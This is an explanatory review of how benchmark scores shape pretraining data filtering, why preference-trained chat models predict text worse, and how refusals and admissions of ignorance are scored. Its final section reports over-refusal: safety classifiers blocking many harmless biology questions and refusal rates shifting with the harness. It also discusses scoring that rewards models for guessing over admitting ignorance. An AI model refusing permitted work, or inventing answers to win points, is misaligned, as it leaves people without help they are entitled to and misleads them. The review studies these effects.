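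Data pruning means training on a chosen part of a corpus in the hope of getting a better model for the same computation. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used a model with 125 million parameters to compute the perplexity of every document in two corpora, the Pile and the web-based Dolma, and kept half of the documents in each. The best half to keep was the one with the highest perplexity for the Pile and the middle one for Dolma. They then trained models with a billion parameters and tested them on 33 benchmarks, rescaling the scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

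| Training text | Perplexity on the original corpus | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, unpruned | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| The Pile, pruned | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, unpruned | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma, pruned | 14.33 | 15.35 |

In both cases the model with the worse perplexity did better on the benchmarks. Ankner and colleagues explain that a model trained on pruned data gives a biased estimate of the original distribution, so its score on that distribution is unlikely to measure its quality fairly. They recommend testing directly on benchmarks.

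Benchmark averages can also hide losses on individual skills. For models with three billion parameters trained on the Pile, pruning the data raised the average from 18.63 to 20.67 but lowered the score for symbolic problem solving from 4.88 to 2.91. A developer who cared mainly about that skill would have chosen the unpruned data.

Earlier work relied more on perplexity. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) judged pruning methods mainly by perplexity on a test set from the same Common Crawl snapshot as the training data. The same basic filters had removed documents with explicit words or toxic text from both sets. The test therefore cannot show whether a model does worse on the kind of text those filters were meant to remove. It can show whether the later pruning made a model worse at predicting the kinds of text it removed, because only the training data was pruned.

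When Marion and colleagues kept the middle half of the documents ranked by perplexity, test perplexity improved by about 1 percent over training on everything. Random pruning did clearly worse, so the benefit came from the choice of documents. Pruning therefore does not always move perplexity and benchmark scores in opposite directions. But a rise in perplexity on the original corpus is weak evidence against a filter, whether the developer wanted better scores or safer output.

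### Training on one register at a time

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) approached the same question through registers, which are varieties of language tied to situations of use. They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of twelve kinds of text, drawn from a large web corpus in which most documents already had a register label. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, repeating text where a register had fewer. They copied their set-up from FineWeb, the collection behind FineWeb-Edu, so they used essentially the same benchmarks as Wettig and colleagues.

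| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both instructive and informational | 46.5% |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Informational text in general | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
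| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The good result for opinion and the poor one for news surprised the researchers. The two kinds of test are most likely to give conflicting results for news. A model trained only on news would probably predict the Penn Treebank and the One Billion Word Benchmark well, but it did worse on the question benchmarks than a model trained on forum discussions.

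The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The model trained on instructions beat almost all the others on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, but was among the worst on MMLU. The one trained on informational text led on MMLU and ARC. The one trained on opinion text did best on three benchmarks of commonsense and social reasoning. The results for instructions and informational text match those of Wettig and colleagues, who used a different corpus, labels and method, so the pattern is probably real.

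Myntti and colleagues then combined registers in equal shares. Adding opinion to a mix of instructive and descriptive text raised the average from 46.6 to 47.5 percent. A model trained on FineWeb averaged 46.6 percent. Adding narrative lowered the mix's average to 47.2, and adding forum discussions as well lowered it to 46.4. Every addition also reduced the share of the other registers, so the drop does not prove that forum text is harmful.

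Reviews and opinion blogs contain more anger and ridicule than encyclopedia articles do, so a toxicity filter probably removes more of them. Losing that text could lower a model's scores on commonsense benchmarks, even if none of the benchmark questions contain abuse.

The model trained on lyrics and poems scored lowest, partly because of the choice of tests. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that none of their benchmarks measures the poetic abilities one would expect it to have, and that these abilities may still be worth having. The corpus also had only 20 billion tokens of such text, so the model was trained on it about five times. The researchers doubt that this repetition explains the result, because the model already scored poorly during the first pass.

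### How benchmark scores decide which filters survive

FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text, shows how benchmark results shape the data other developers use. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe training more than 70 models to choose its filters. For each candidate filter, they trained two small models on different samples of the filtered data and compared their average benchmark score with that of the previous version of the dataset. They chose benchmarks on which small models scored above chance, improved steadily during training and got similar scores from one run to the next. These properties help in comparing datasets, but they are unrelated to how much of human writing the questions cover.

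At one point the data still trailed C4 on HellaSwag, so Penedo and colleagues tried C4's own filtering rules. Together, the rules they tried matched C4's score. The most effective single rule removed every line without closing punctuation, but it also removed about 30 percent of all tokens, so they left it out. They then searched for gentler rules. From more than 50 statistics about documents they derived 16 candidate filters, and they kept the three that raised the benchmark average most. These remove a document if

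- at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together the three rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent. They target text with short lines, little closing punctuation and repeated lines, which includes song lyrics as well as menus and lists of links. If the rules removed most lyrics, none of the benchmarks would have revealed it.

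Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu in a similar way. They had a large language model rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, focusing on grade-school and middle-school material. They then trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to score all of FineWeb. Of the thresholds they tried, 3 gave the best compromise between knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU and others such as HellaSwag. This left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. MMLU accuracy rose from 33 to 37 percent and ARC from 46 to 57 percent. The share of pages about education and history grew, while that of pages about business, entertainment and travel shrank.

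They also tested both versions on Paloma. The FineWeb-Edu model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. The FineWeb model did better on general web text, Reddit, 4chan, Gab, the manosphere and tweets in African-American English. Filtering for educational value thus worsened prediction of abusive forums and a minority dialect, as the toxicity filters did in the studies by Welbl and by Xu. Nobody could tell from these scores alone whether the developer had filtered for educational value or toxicity. Developers treat the result as an improvement because the benchmark scores went up.

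*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), turned this routine into a competition. Teams select training data from 240 trillion tokens of web text that the organizers published. Every team at a given scale uses the same training recipe, and the organizers judge the data by the model's scores on 53 benchmark tasks. Their own entry selects pages with the DCLM-fasttext filter, a classifier that learns from examples what a good page looks like. The organizers tried several sets of examples and compared the resulting models. The core score in the table is the average over 22 of the tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores zero.

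| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to instructions, and popular explanations from Reddit | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

This filter favors web pages that read like answers to questions, which is also what most benchmarks require. The organizers also used benchmark scores to choose how strict the filter should be. Keeping the top 10 percent of documents gave a higher core score than keeping the top 15 percent (41.0 against 39.8), but the scores on all 53 tasks were nearly equal (21.4 against 21.5). Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for selecting text. The human judges were presumably assessing something other than whether a text would improve scores on these tasks.

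Other developers then combined the two collections to train a small open model. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes the model, reports that FineWeb-Edu gave better scores on MMLU, ARC and another science benchmark, while DCLM gave better scores on HellaSwag and a commonsense benchmark. The developers tested several ratios and chose 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM. By then, the subjects of a few benchmarks had influenced the filters, the two collections and the ratio between them.

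Benchmarks can also shape held-out corpora. Yandex chose its validation texts partly by how well the loss on them agreed with benchmark scores, so perplexity on those texts is no longer an independent check on the benchmarks.

### What happens to safety filters

A developer who ranks filters by benchmark score has a reason to weaken or drop a safety filter that lowers the score. Longpre and colleagues' stricter toxicity filters did lower scores. Direct evidence that a developer gave up a safety filter for this reason would include a comparison of scores with and without the filter, and a decision based on that comparison. The accounts of FineWeb and DCLM contain only indirect evidence.

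FineWeb includes one filter of this kind, a blocklist of adult websites. Penedo and colleagues applied it together with a language filter and several rules against low-quality and repetitive text. These filters together raised the scores, and they kept them, but they did not test the blocklist alone, so its effect is unknown. They later tried some of C4's rules but not its list of bad words, and they give no reason for leaving it out. They matched C4's HellaSwag score without the list, so C4's advantage probably did not come from it.

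DCLM's organizers first compared four existing collections and adopted the filtering rules of RefinedWeb, which had the highest core score, 36.9. Dolma, whose developers remove toxic text with rules and classifiers, scored 35.0, and C4, which uses a bad-word list, scored 34.2. Choosing RefinedWeb's rules meant passing over both safety filters. But the ranking cannot show how the safety filters affected the scores, because the collections differ in many other ways. In a separate test, changing only the method of extracting text from web pages changed the core score by more than three points. Li and colleagues list safety among the areas they would like the competition to cover in future.

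Choosing training data to raise benchmark scores can increase or reduce the amount of unsafe text, depending on the benchmark's questions. The best mix for MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu filter both cut adult pages to almost nothing, so developers who aim at MMLU get much of the effect of a filter for sexual content without intending to. The best mix for HellaSwag raised the share of adult pages from 1.1 to 2.7 percent. The increase could be noise because the category is so small, and the best mix for both benchmarks together contained slightly fewer adult pages than the original corpus. But if adult pages do improve HellaSwag scores, a filter for sexual content would seem to lower performance when tested on HellaSwag but not on MMLU.

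A safety filter is also at a disadvantage because none of the benchmarks used for FineWeb measures whether a model's own writing is civil. Making the output less toxic therefore doesn't raise the score, and removing useful pages by mistake can lower it. The filter can raise the score only if the replacement text is more useful for answering the questions than the text it removed.

### Selecting text that resembles the test

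Some researchers explicitly use benchmarks to choose training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, a method developed at Apple that selects web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. BETR first converts the questions and a sample of 10 million pages into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. It then ranks the sampled pages by their similarity to each of more than 14,000 questions, and a page's score is its best rank for any question. A simple classifier learns to recognize the top tenth of the sample and picks similar pages from the full corpus.

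The researchers trained more than 500 models and found that BETR reached the same benchmark accuracy as the best existing filters with 35 to 55 percent of the computation. It also gave them close control over what a model was good at. When they selected pages similar to questions from PIQA alone, the model scored 82.6 percent on PIQA and 27.0 on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25. When they selected pages similar to MMLU questions, the model scored 74.1 on PIQA and 53.0 on MMLU. Both models had seven billion parameters and had read the same amount of text. A developer who tested them only on MMLU would have badly underestimated the first model.

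*OPUS* (2026) describes a system that collects the training documents most similar to a benchmark's validation questions, up to 30 million tokens, and uses them to guide the choice of training data throughout the run. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) instead uses 10,000 Wikipedia passages as the target for data selection and introduces the benchmarks only after training. This avoids fitting the data directly to the benchmark questions, but it still favors encyclopedic content, which is closer to MMLU's subjects than to HellaSwag's.

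### General ability or overlap with the test

Defenders of benchmark-driven selection can argue that models learn more from some text than from other text. A page that explains photosynthesis contains facts and chains of reasoning, and training on it may improve a model at many things, including things that no benchmark covers, while a model can learn little from a product page full of prices. On this view, filters such as FineWeb-Edu's lead to high benchmark scores because they improve the model, and the resemblance between the pages they select and the benchmark questions is a by-product.

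Some of the evidence fits this view. Wettig and colleagues aimed their combined mix at two benchmarks, and scores rose on eight of the nine benchmarks tested, though unevenly. The largest gains were on easy science questions (7.5 points) and on another science benchmark (5.0 points), whose subjects overlap with MMLU's. Scores rose by 0.4 points on a pronoun resolution benchmark and fell by 0.6 on one about social situations.

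Copied test questions do not explain the gains. When Li and colleagues filtered DCLM's data to remove text that matched MMLU or HellaSwag questions and trained again, scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag. With BETR, it made no difference whether the researchers selected pages similar to a benchmark's training questions or to its test questions. These checks rule out memorized answers, but the filters may still favor the test's subjects and formats at the expense of others.

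Testing models on benchmarks that played no part in selecting their training data comes closer to an answer. BETR's developers divided 49 benchmarks into a core set of 10 common ones and a set of the other 39. They selected one body of text to resemble each set and tested the resulting models on both sets. They also compared these models with ones trained on DCLM's own selection.

| Training text | Average on the 10 core benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
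|---|---|---|
| Selected to resemble the core set | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Selected to resemble the other set | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's selection | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with training on DCLM's selection, training on the text chosen for the core set raised the score on the core benchmarks by 1.7 points and lowered the score on the others by 2.1. An improvement in general ability should have raised both scores. Which selection looks better depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. The text chosen for the core set gives a higher weighted average only if the core benchmarks carry more than 55 percent of the weight. Weighting all 49 benchmarks equally would give them 20 percent.

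The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of a gain is general. A model trained on unfiltered text scored 63.3 on the core set. Selecting text to resemble the core questions raised the score by 3.2 points, and selecting text to resemble the other 39 benchmarks raised it by 1.7, so about half of the improvement was possible without using the core questions. On a second corpus, the gains were 2.6 and 1.7 points, and the share was about two thirds. These shares are probably upper limits for general ability, because the two sets have no benchmarks in common but may share subjects and question formats.

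The defenders are partly right, because removing useless text does seem to make models better at a range of tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that once the researchers were targeting more than about five of the other benchmarks, performance on the core set kept improving as they added more. But a substantial part of the gain on any familiar benchmark comes from training on text that resembles its questions, and a model can lose other abilities as a result.

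Neither set of benchmarks was designed to test what a model loses when a filter removes a particular register, such as lyrics or forum discussions. To test this, a researcher could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same small amount of further training on the missing register, then compare them on tasks that depend on it. If the filter has improved general ability, the filtered model should catch up quickly. If it still performs worse, the removed text had probably taught something that the benchmarks did not measure.

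## Why chat models trained on human preferences predict text worse

Chat models predict most text worse than the base models they came from, including encyclopedia articles and research papers that nobody would want to remove from a test. Unlike filtering, preference training leaves no gaps in the training data, because it removes no text. Much of the difference comes from the objective that developers train chat models on.

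### The distribution that preference training aims for

For a given prompt, let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole reply *y*, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward, usually a second model's prediction of how highly people would rate *y*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model that maximizes average reward alone would put all its probability on the single reply with the highest reward. This happens even if the rewards are perfectly accurate and many other replies are nearly as good.

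Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the base model. The trained model *p* maximizes

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is the base distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and then rescaled:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

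*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof line by line. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(p) = \beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{p(y)} = \beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{Z\,p^*(y)}{p(y)} = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on *p*, and the divergence in the second is zero only when *p* equals *p*\*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the optimum is the same when the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. Developers use such rewards to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

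### When the loss rises and when it falls

Taking logarithms of *p*\* shows that training changes the loss on a reply by ln Z − *r*(*y*)/β. For test replies that follow a distribution Q, the average change is

$$\Delta(Q) = \ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y Q(y)\,r(y)$$

This is in nats per reply, so dividing by the reply's length gives the change per token.

Suppose Q is what the base model would write. Then Z is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over Q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so the change cannot be negative. It is zero only if every reply the base model might write has the same reward.

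The loss falls only if the average reward of the test replies is above β ln Z. Unless all the rewards are equal, this threshold is higher than the average reward of the base model's own replies, so even inoffensive text may score below it. Replies drawn from *p*\* have an average reward above the threshold, and the loss on them falls by D(*p*\*‖*p*₀).

As an example, suppose a base model answers a factual question in one of three ways, and β is 0.5.

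| Reply | Reward | Base model | Trained model | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, full explanation | 2 | 20% | 67% | −1.22 |
| Bare correct answer | 1 | 70% | 32% | +0.78 |
| Rude answer | 0 | 10% | 0.6% | +2.78 |

On the base model's own mix of replies, the trained model's loss is 0.58 nats higher. Removing the rude answers from the test only reduces the gap to 0.34 nats, because most of the remaining replies are bare correct answers. Friendly explanations would have to make up at least 39 percent of the cleaned test for the trained model to have the lower loss. Cleaning the test was enough in the earlier civil-reply example because there was only one harmless reply. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.25 widens the gap on the cleaned test to 1.56 nats.

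The part of the penalty that comes from removing bare correct answers is unintended. It differs from the unintended penalty of a filter because the trained model may know the answer as well as before and only word it differently.

The penalty for drifting from the base model does little to keep held-out loss from rising. It is averaged over the trained model's own text, so replies that the model has stopped writing barely affect it. Those replies count heavily in the rise in loss on the base model's text, which is the divergence in the other direction, D(*p*₀‖*p*). *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during reinforcement learning. Raising β, the weight of the penalty, sharply reduced the divergence that the training penalizes, but the other fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large.

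In practice, training can also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each answer as valid or invalid, and a model that cannot represent *p*\* exactly. As β shrinks, any gain in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs the penalty for distance from the base model, so training tends towards a narrow set of valid answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not change.

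*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes the standard recipe, in which developers fine-tune the base model on example answers before training it with the reward. The penalty measures drift from that fine-tuned model, so the formula covers only the second part of the change from base model to chat model. The recipe can also include a term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text, which directly counteracts the rise in loss.

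Finally, the rewards apply only to replies to prompts, so the formula does not determine the loss on other text, such as Wikipedia articles. That loss depends on how far the changes carry over from chat, which can only be found by measuring the loss directly.

### Llama 2 and OLMo on nine corpora

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared two base models, Meta's Llama 2 and the first OLMo, with preference-trained versions of them. These were Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 (also built on Llama 2) and a version of OLMo. The researchers measured perplexity on nine corpora:

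- Wikipedia, C4 and arXiv papers, which are common in pretraining data
- BBC news stories and arXiv papers that appeared after the models' development
- Humpback, a set of instructions with answers
- OASST1 and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections, which consist of conversations with chat assistants

The preference-trained models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine corpora. Li, Shi and colleagues did not find this surprising for web pages and papers, but they stress that it also held for instructions and conversations, which are closest to what the models were trained for.

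They then trained every model further on text from each corpus. The preference-trained models still did worse, again including on the chat corpora. The extra training should have removed much of the difference if it came only from a change in the models' style or from the test documents' lack of chat formatting.

A model's probabilities can also be too sharp or too flat even when its guesses are in the right order. To check for this, the researchers counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one when predicting the last words of LAMBADA passages. This count depends only on the order of the guesses.

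| Model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, Chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, Chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The models' ranking of their guesses got worse, so rescaling the probabilities could not fully repair their predictions. The larger model's ranking worsened mostly further down the list. It made 40 percent more wrong guesses, but its exact matches fell by only about one point.

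Wikipedia articles and research papers contain little abuse, so removing offensive text from these corpora would not have restored the scores.

### Probability on a few continuations

According to Li, Shi and colleagues, preference training concentrates probability on a small set of continuations. When a preference-trained model continued its own text, it gave its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text.

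The researchers also drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They sampled the base model more conservatively so that both models' answers had about the same variety of short word sequences. The preference-trained model's answers still repeated one another far more. On average, 60 percent of its answers to a prompt shared a sequence of ten tokens, and a quarter shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence. Nearly all of its 100 answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript contained the same long passages in the same order, with varied text in between.

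They call these passages anchor spans and suggest that the spans work like an outline. A model can keep a long answer coherent more easily if it can rely on what it will write later, which it cannot do if it preserves all the uncertainty of human writing. On this view, there is a lasting trade-off between predicting text and using it to act, at least for a model of fixed size.

One of their measurements complicates this account. On human text, the preference-trained models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. The narrowing appeared only when the models continued their own writing. Held-out text is human text, so the higher loss can't be explained just by the models putting nearly all their probability on one word. More likely, they put it on the wrong words, as the LAMBADA results also suggest.

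Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found a similar pattern in several pairs of base and aligned models in *LLM Probability Concentration*. When they replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the number of plausible next tokens jumped, then shrank again as the model kept writing. Human text that the model would not have written may have a milder version of the same effect at every step of a perplexity test.

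### Whether the reward favored the chat data

The results on chat corpora may have a simpler explanation. By the formula, the loss on a set of replies falls only if their average reward is above β ln Z, and the average reward of the replies in these corpora may have been too low.

Anthropic's data provides some evidence for this. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the preferred one was only the better of the two. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju scored the replies in a subset of about 100,000 pairs with the Perspective API and found that 5.7 percent of the preferred replies and 8.6 percent of the rejected ones had a toxicity above 0.5. Too few replies were toxic for toxicity to explain much of the gap, but a later reward model could easily rate many of the civil replies as poor too. Conversations also include the users' messages, which preference training gives a model no reason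 to predict well. If the perplexity covered those messages, they would have worsened the trained models' scores.

This explanation is still possible even though every model was trained further on each corpus and so had the chance to learn the style of the conversations. A model that starts further from a target needs more training to reach it, so after a fixed amount it can still predict the text worse without having permanently lost any ability. The preference-trained models also had lower perplexity on their own answers than base models had on theirs, but this would be expected whether the cause is planning ahead or a reward that favors a narrow style.

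A direct test would be to rate the replies in the corpus with the reward model from training, then compare the two models' losses on the highest-rated replies. If the trained model predicted those better than the base model did, the chat result would depend on which replies the corpus contained. If it still did worse, the formula would have failed and the case for a deeper trade-off would be stronger. *Predicting vs. Acting* does not report such a test. The simpler explanation probably accounts for much of the chat result, and offensive text in the test plays at most a small role under either explanation.

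### Newer models and reasoning models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced it. Held-out losses for newer pairs of base and chat models appear mostly in work on other subjects. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy Alibaba's Qwen3 models lose when developers store their parameters less precisely. For comparison, they also tested the uncompressed models before and after post-training, which is everything the developer does after pretraining. The post-trained versions can reason before answering.

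The table gives the rise in log loss on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) and on a sample of C4, next to the change in accuracy on six commonsense and science benchmarks and on MMLU.

| Parameters | Rise in loss, WikiText-2 | Rise in loss, C4 | Average of six benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.50 | 0.40 | 56.5 → 52.9 | 52.3 → 47.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.58 | 0.36 | 63.8 → 61.6 | 61.0 → 60.0 |
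| 4 billion | 0.55 | 0.36 | 68.8 → 68.2 | 73.0 → 69.7 |
| 8 billion | 0.33 | 0.25 | 71.3 → 71.2 | 76.7 → 74.7 |
| 14 billion | 0.30 | 0.21 | 73.7 → 74.4 | 80.7 → 78.5 |

Even the smallest rise in loss on Wikipedia text, 0.30 nats, is about as large as the rise caused by Welbl and colleagues' strictest toxicity filter, which also cut LAMBADA accuracy by 15 points. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved slightly on the six benchmarks and lost about two points on MMLU. Most of the extra loss in the larger models therefore seems to come from a change in how they distribute probability, though they also seem to have lost a little knowledge or skill. The smallest model clearly lost more ability.

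*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports perplexities of 9.73 and 13.55 for the post-trained model with 8 billion parameters, close to the 9.71 and 13.3 above, so the measurements are reliable. But they do not isolate the effect of training on human preferences, because post-training has several stages.

Yang and colleagues help separate those stages. They measure a model's branching factor, which is *e* raised to the average entropy per token of its own output, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the branching factor was two to five times lower in aligned models than in base models. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

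In one set of models that developers had published at each stage of training, fine-tuning on example answers reduced the branching factor on a story-writing task from 4.05 to 2.35. Either of two methods of preference training then reduced it only to 2.17, so about nine tenths of the narrowing happened before any reward was used. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning on examples caused a larger drop than preference training in the model with 7 billion parameters (42.3 percent, against 20.5), but a smaller one in the model with 13 billion (14.9 percent, against 25.6). The reward-weighted formula can explain only the preference stage, so rewards alone can't fully explain chat models' higher loss.

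Reasoning models' output is even less varied than that of ordinary chat models. Yang and colleagues found that, on MMLU questions, Llama models fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a lower branching factor than ordinary chat versions of Llama at every output length they compared. This does not prove that reasoning models predict human text worse, since the branching factor describes only a model's own output.

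Narrowing may also require little change inside the model. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had a base model with 70 billion parameters write answers, with a small aligned model supplying a word whenever the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to lower the branching factor. They infer that low-branching continuations already exist in the base model and that alignment mainly steers it toward them. If so, much of the base model's ability to predict other text could survive alignment, though the LAMBADA results suggest that some is lost.

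Some of what models lose in preference training is useful. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that aligned models did worse at several tasks that call for unpredictability, including games where the best strategy is to vary moves at random. The paper adds that this weakness may be good for safety, because such strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons, meaning that their probabilities matched actual frequencies less well. Log loss penalizes poor calibration directly, even when the model's first choice is right.

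The same paper offers the best evidence that post-training does not have to harm prediction. Its method trains models to cover the full range of plausible answers. On tasks outside the training data, these models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, they tied in 28 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1. These tasks test whether a model can adapt its predictions to examples in the prompt, so the results may not extend to ordinary web text. The results also do not show whether one model can predict this well and be as good an assistant as a model trained for reward. Li, Shi and colleagues propose that there is a trade-off between the two.

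## Test questions a model refuses or was never taught

Developers often want a model to refuse certain requests or to know nothing about certain subjects. But on most question benchmarks, a refusal or an admission of ignorance scores no higher than a wrong answer, so a model's overall score can fall because it behaves as designed.

### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because common scoring rules reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero.

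"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead it to score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model trained on unfiltered data knows all the answers. Filtering the training data removes the subject of 20 questions. A model trained on the filtered data scores 85 on average if it guesses on those 20, and 80 if it admits that it doesn't know. It therefore scores lower when it is more honest, even though it knows the same things in both cases.

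Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, each wrong answer costs one point. The guessing model in the example gets 80 + 5 − 15 = 70, and the honest one keeps its 80. A threshold of zero gives the usual scoring.

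They want to add such thresholds to established benchmarks, because a separate test for invented facts would have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They also stress that the threshold must be stated. If it is hidden, a model that rarely guesses does best under some penalties and one that often guesses does best under others, so the ranking depends on a number missing from the models' instructions.

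This rule helps only models that can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. Cautious wording is a poor substitute for an explicit "I don't know". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 percent, so a grader who gave credit for hedging would often reward wrong answers.

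The proposal also leaves two cases unsolved. Many multiple-choice benchmarks take the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model cannot abstain. A model that could answer correctly but refuses for safety gets zero under either rule, one point less than a model that gives the answer.

### Refusals and substitute answers

Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to decide whether to count answers from a substitute model. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to detect requests for restricted biology tasks. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model instead of Claude Fable 5.

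According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis included the Opus 4.8 answers in the score. Another company, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

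The choice matters most for individual subjects. Suppose a model refuses 8 percent of all tasks and gets 70 percent of the others right, and a substitute gets 60 percent of the refused tasks right.

| Treatment of refusals | Overall score | Score on a subject the model always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 64.4% | 0% |
| Count the substitute's answers | 69.2% | 60% |
| Leave those tasks out | 70.0% | None |

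The blended score measures what a customer receives, but it counts another model's work as the main model's. Counting refusals as failures measures what the main model delivers on its own. Leaving out refused tasks compares models on different questions, unless the tester drops the same tasks for every model. None of these scores measures how much biology the main model knows.

Part of the penalty for refusals comes from harmless questions. Anthropic says it knew that its classifiers would block many legitimate biology questions and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. An independent tester who publishes as seconds0 put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked every question in high-school biology and 73 percent of those in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all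 120. Each subject had few questions, and Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, so the exact rates mean little. But if these blocks gave a model a score of zero in high-school biology, that score would clearly not show that dangerous knowledge had been removed.

A model's refusal rate depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. When the biology software company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on several biology benchmarks, the model refused 49.3 percent of the time on one of them in a harness called Pi and 16.8 percent in Anthropic's own Claude Code. If refusals count as failures, the choice of harness alone could change the score by up to 32.5 points. Claude Opus 5 instead refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark that was not about biosecurity. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the refusal rate and the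 harness.

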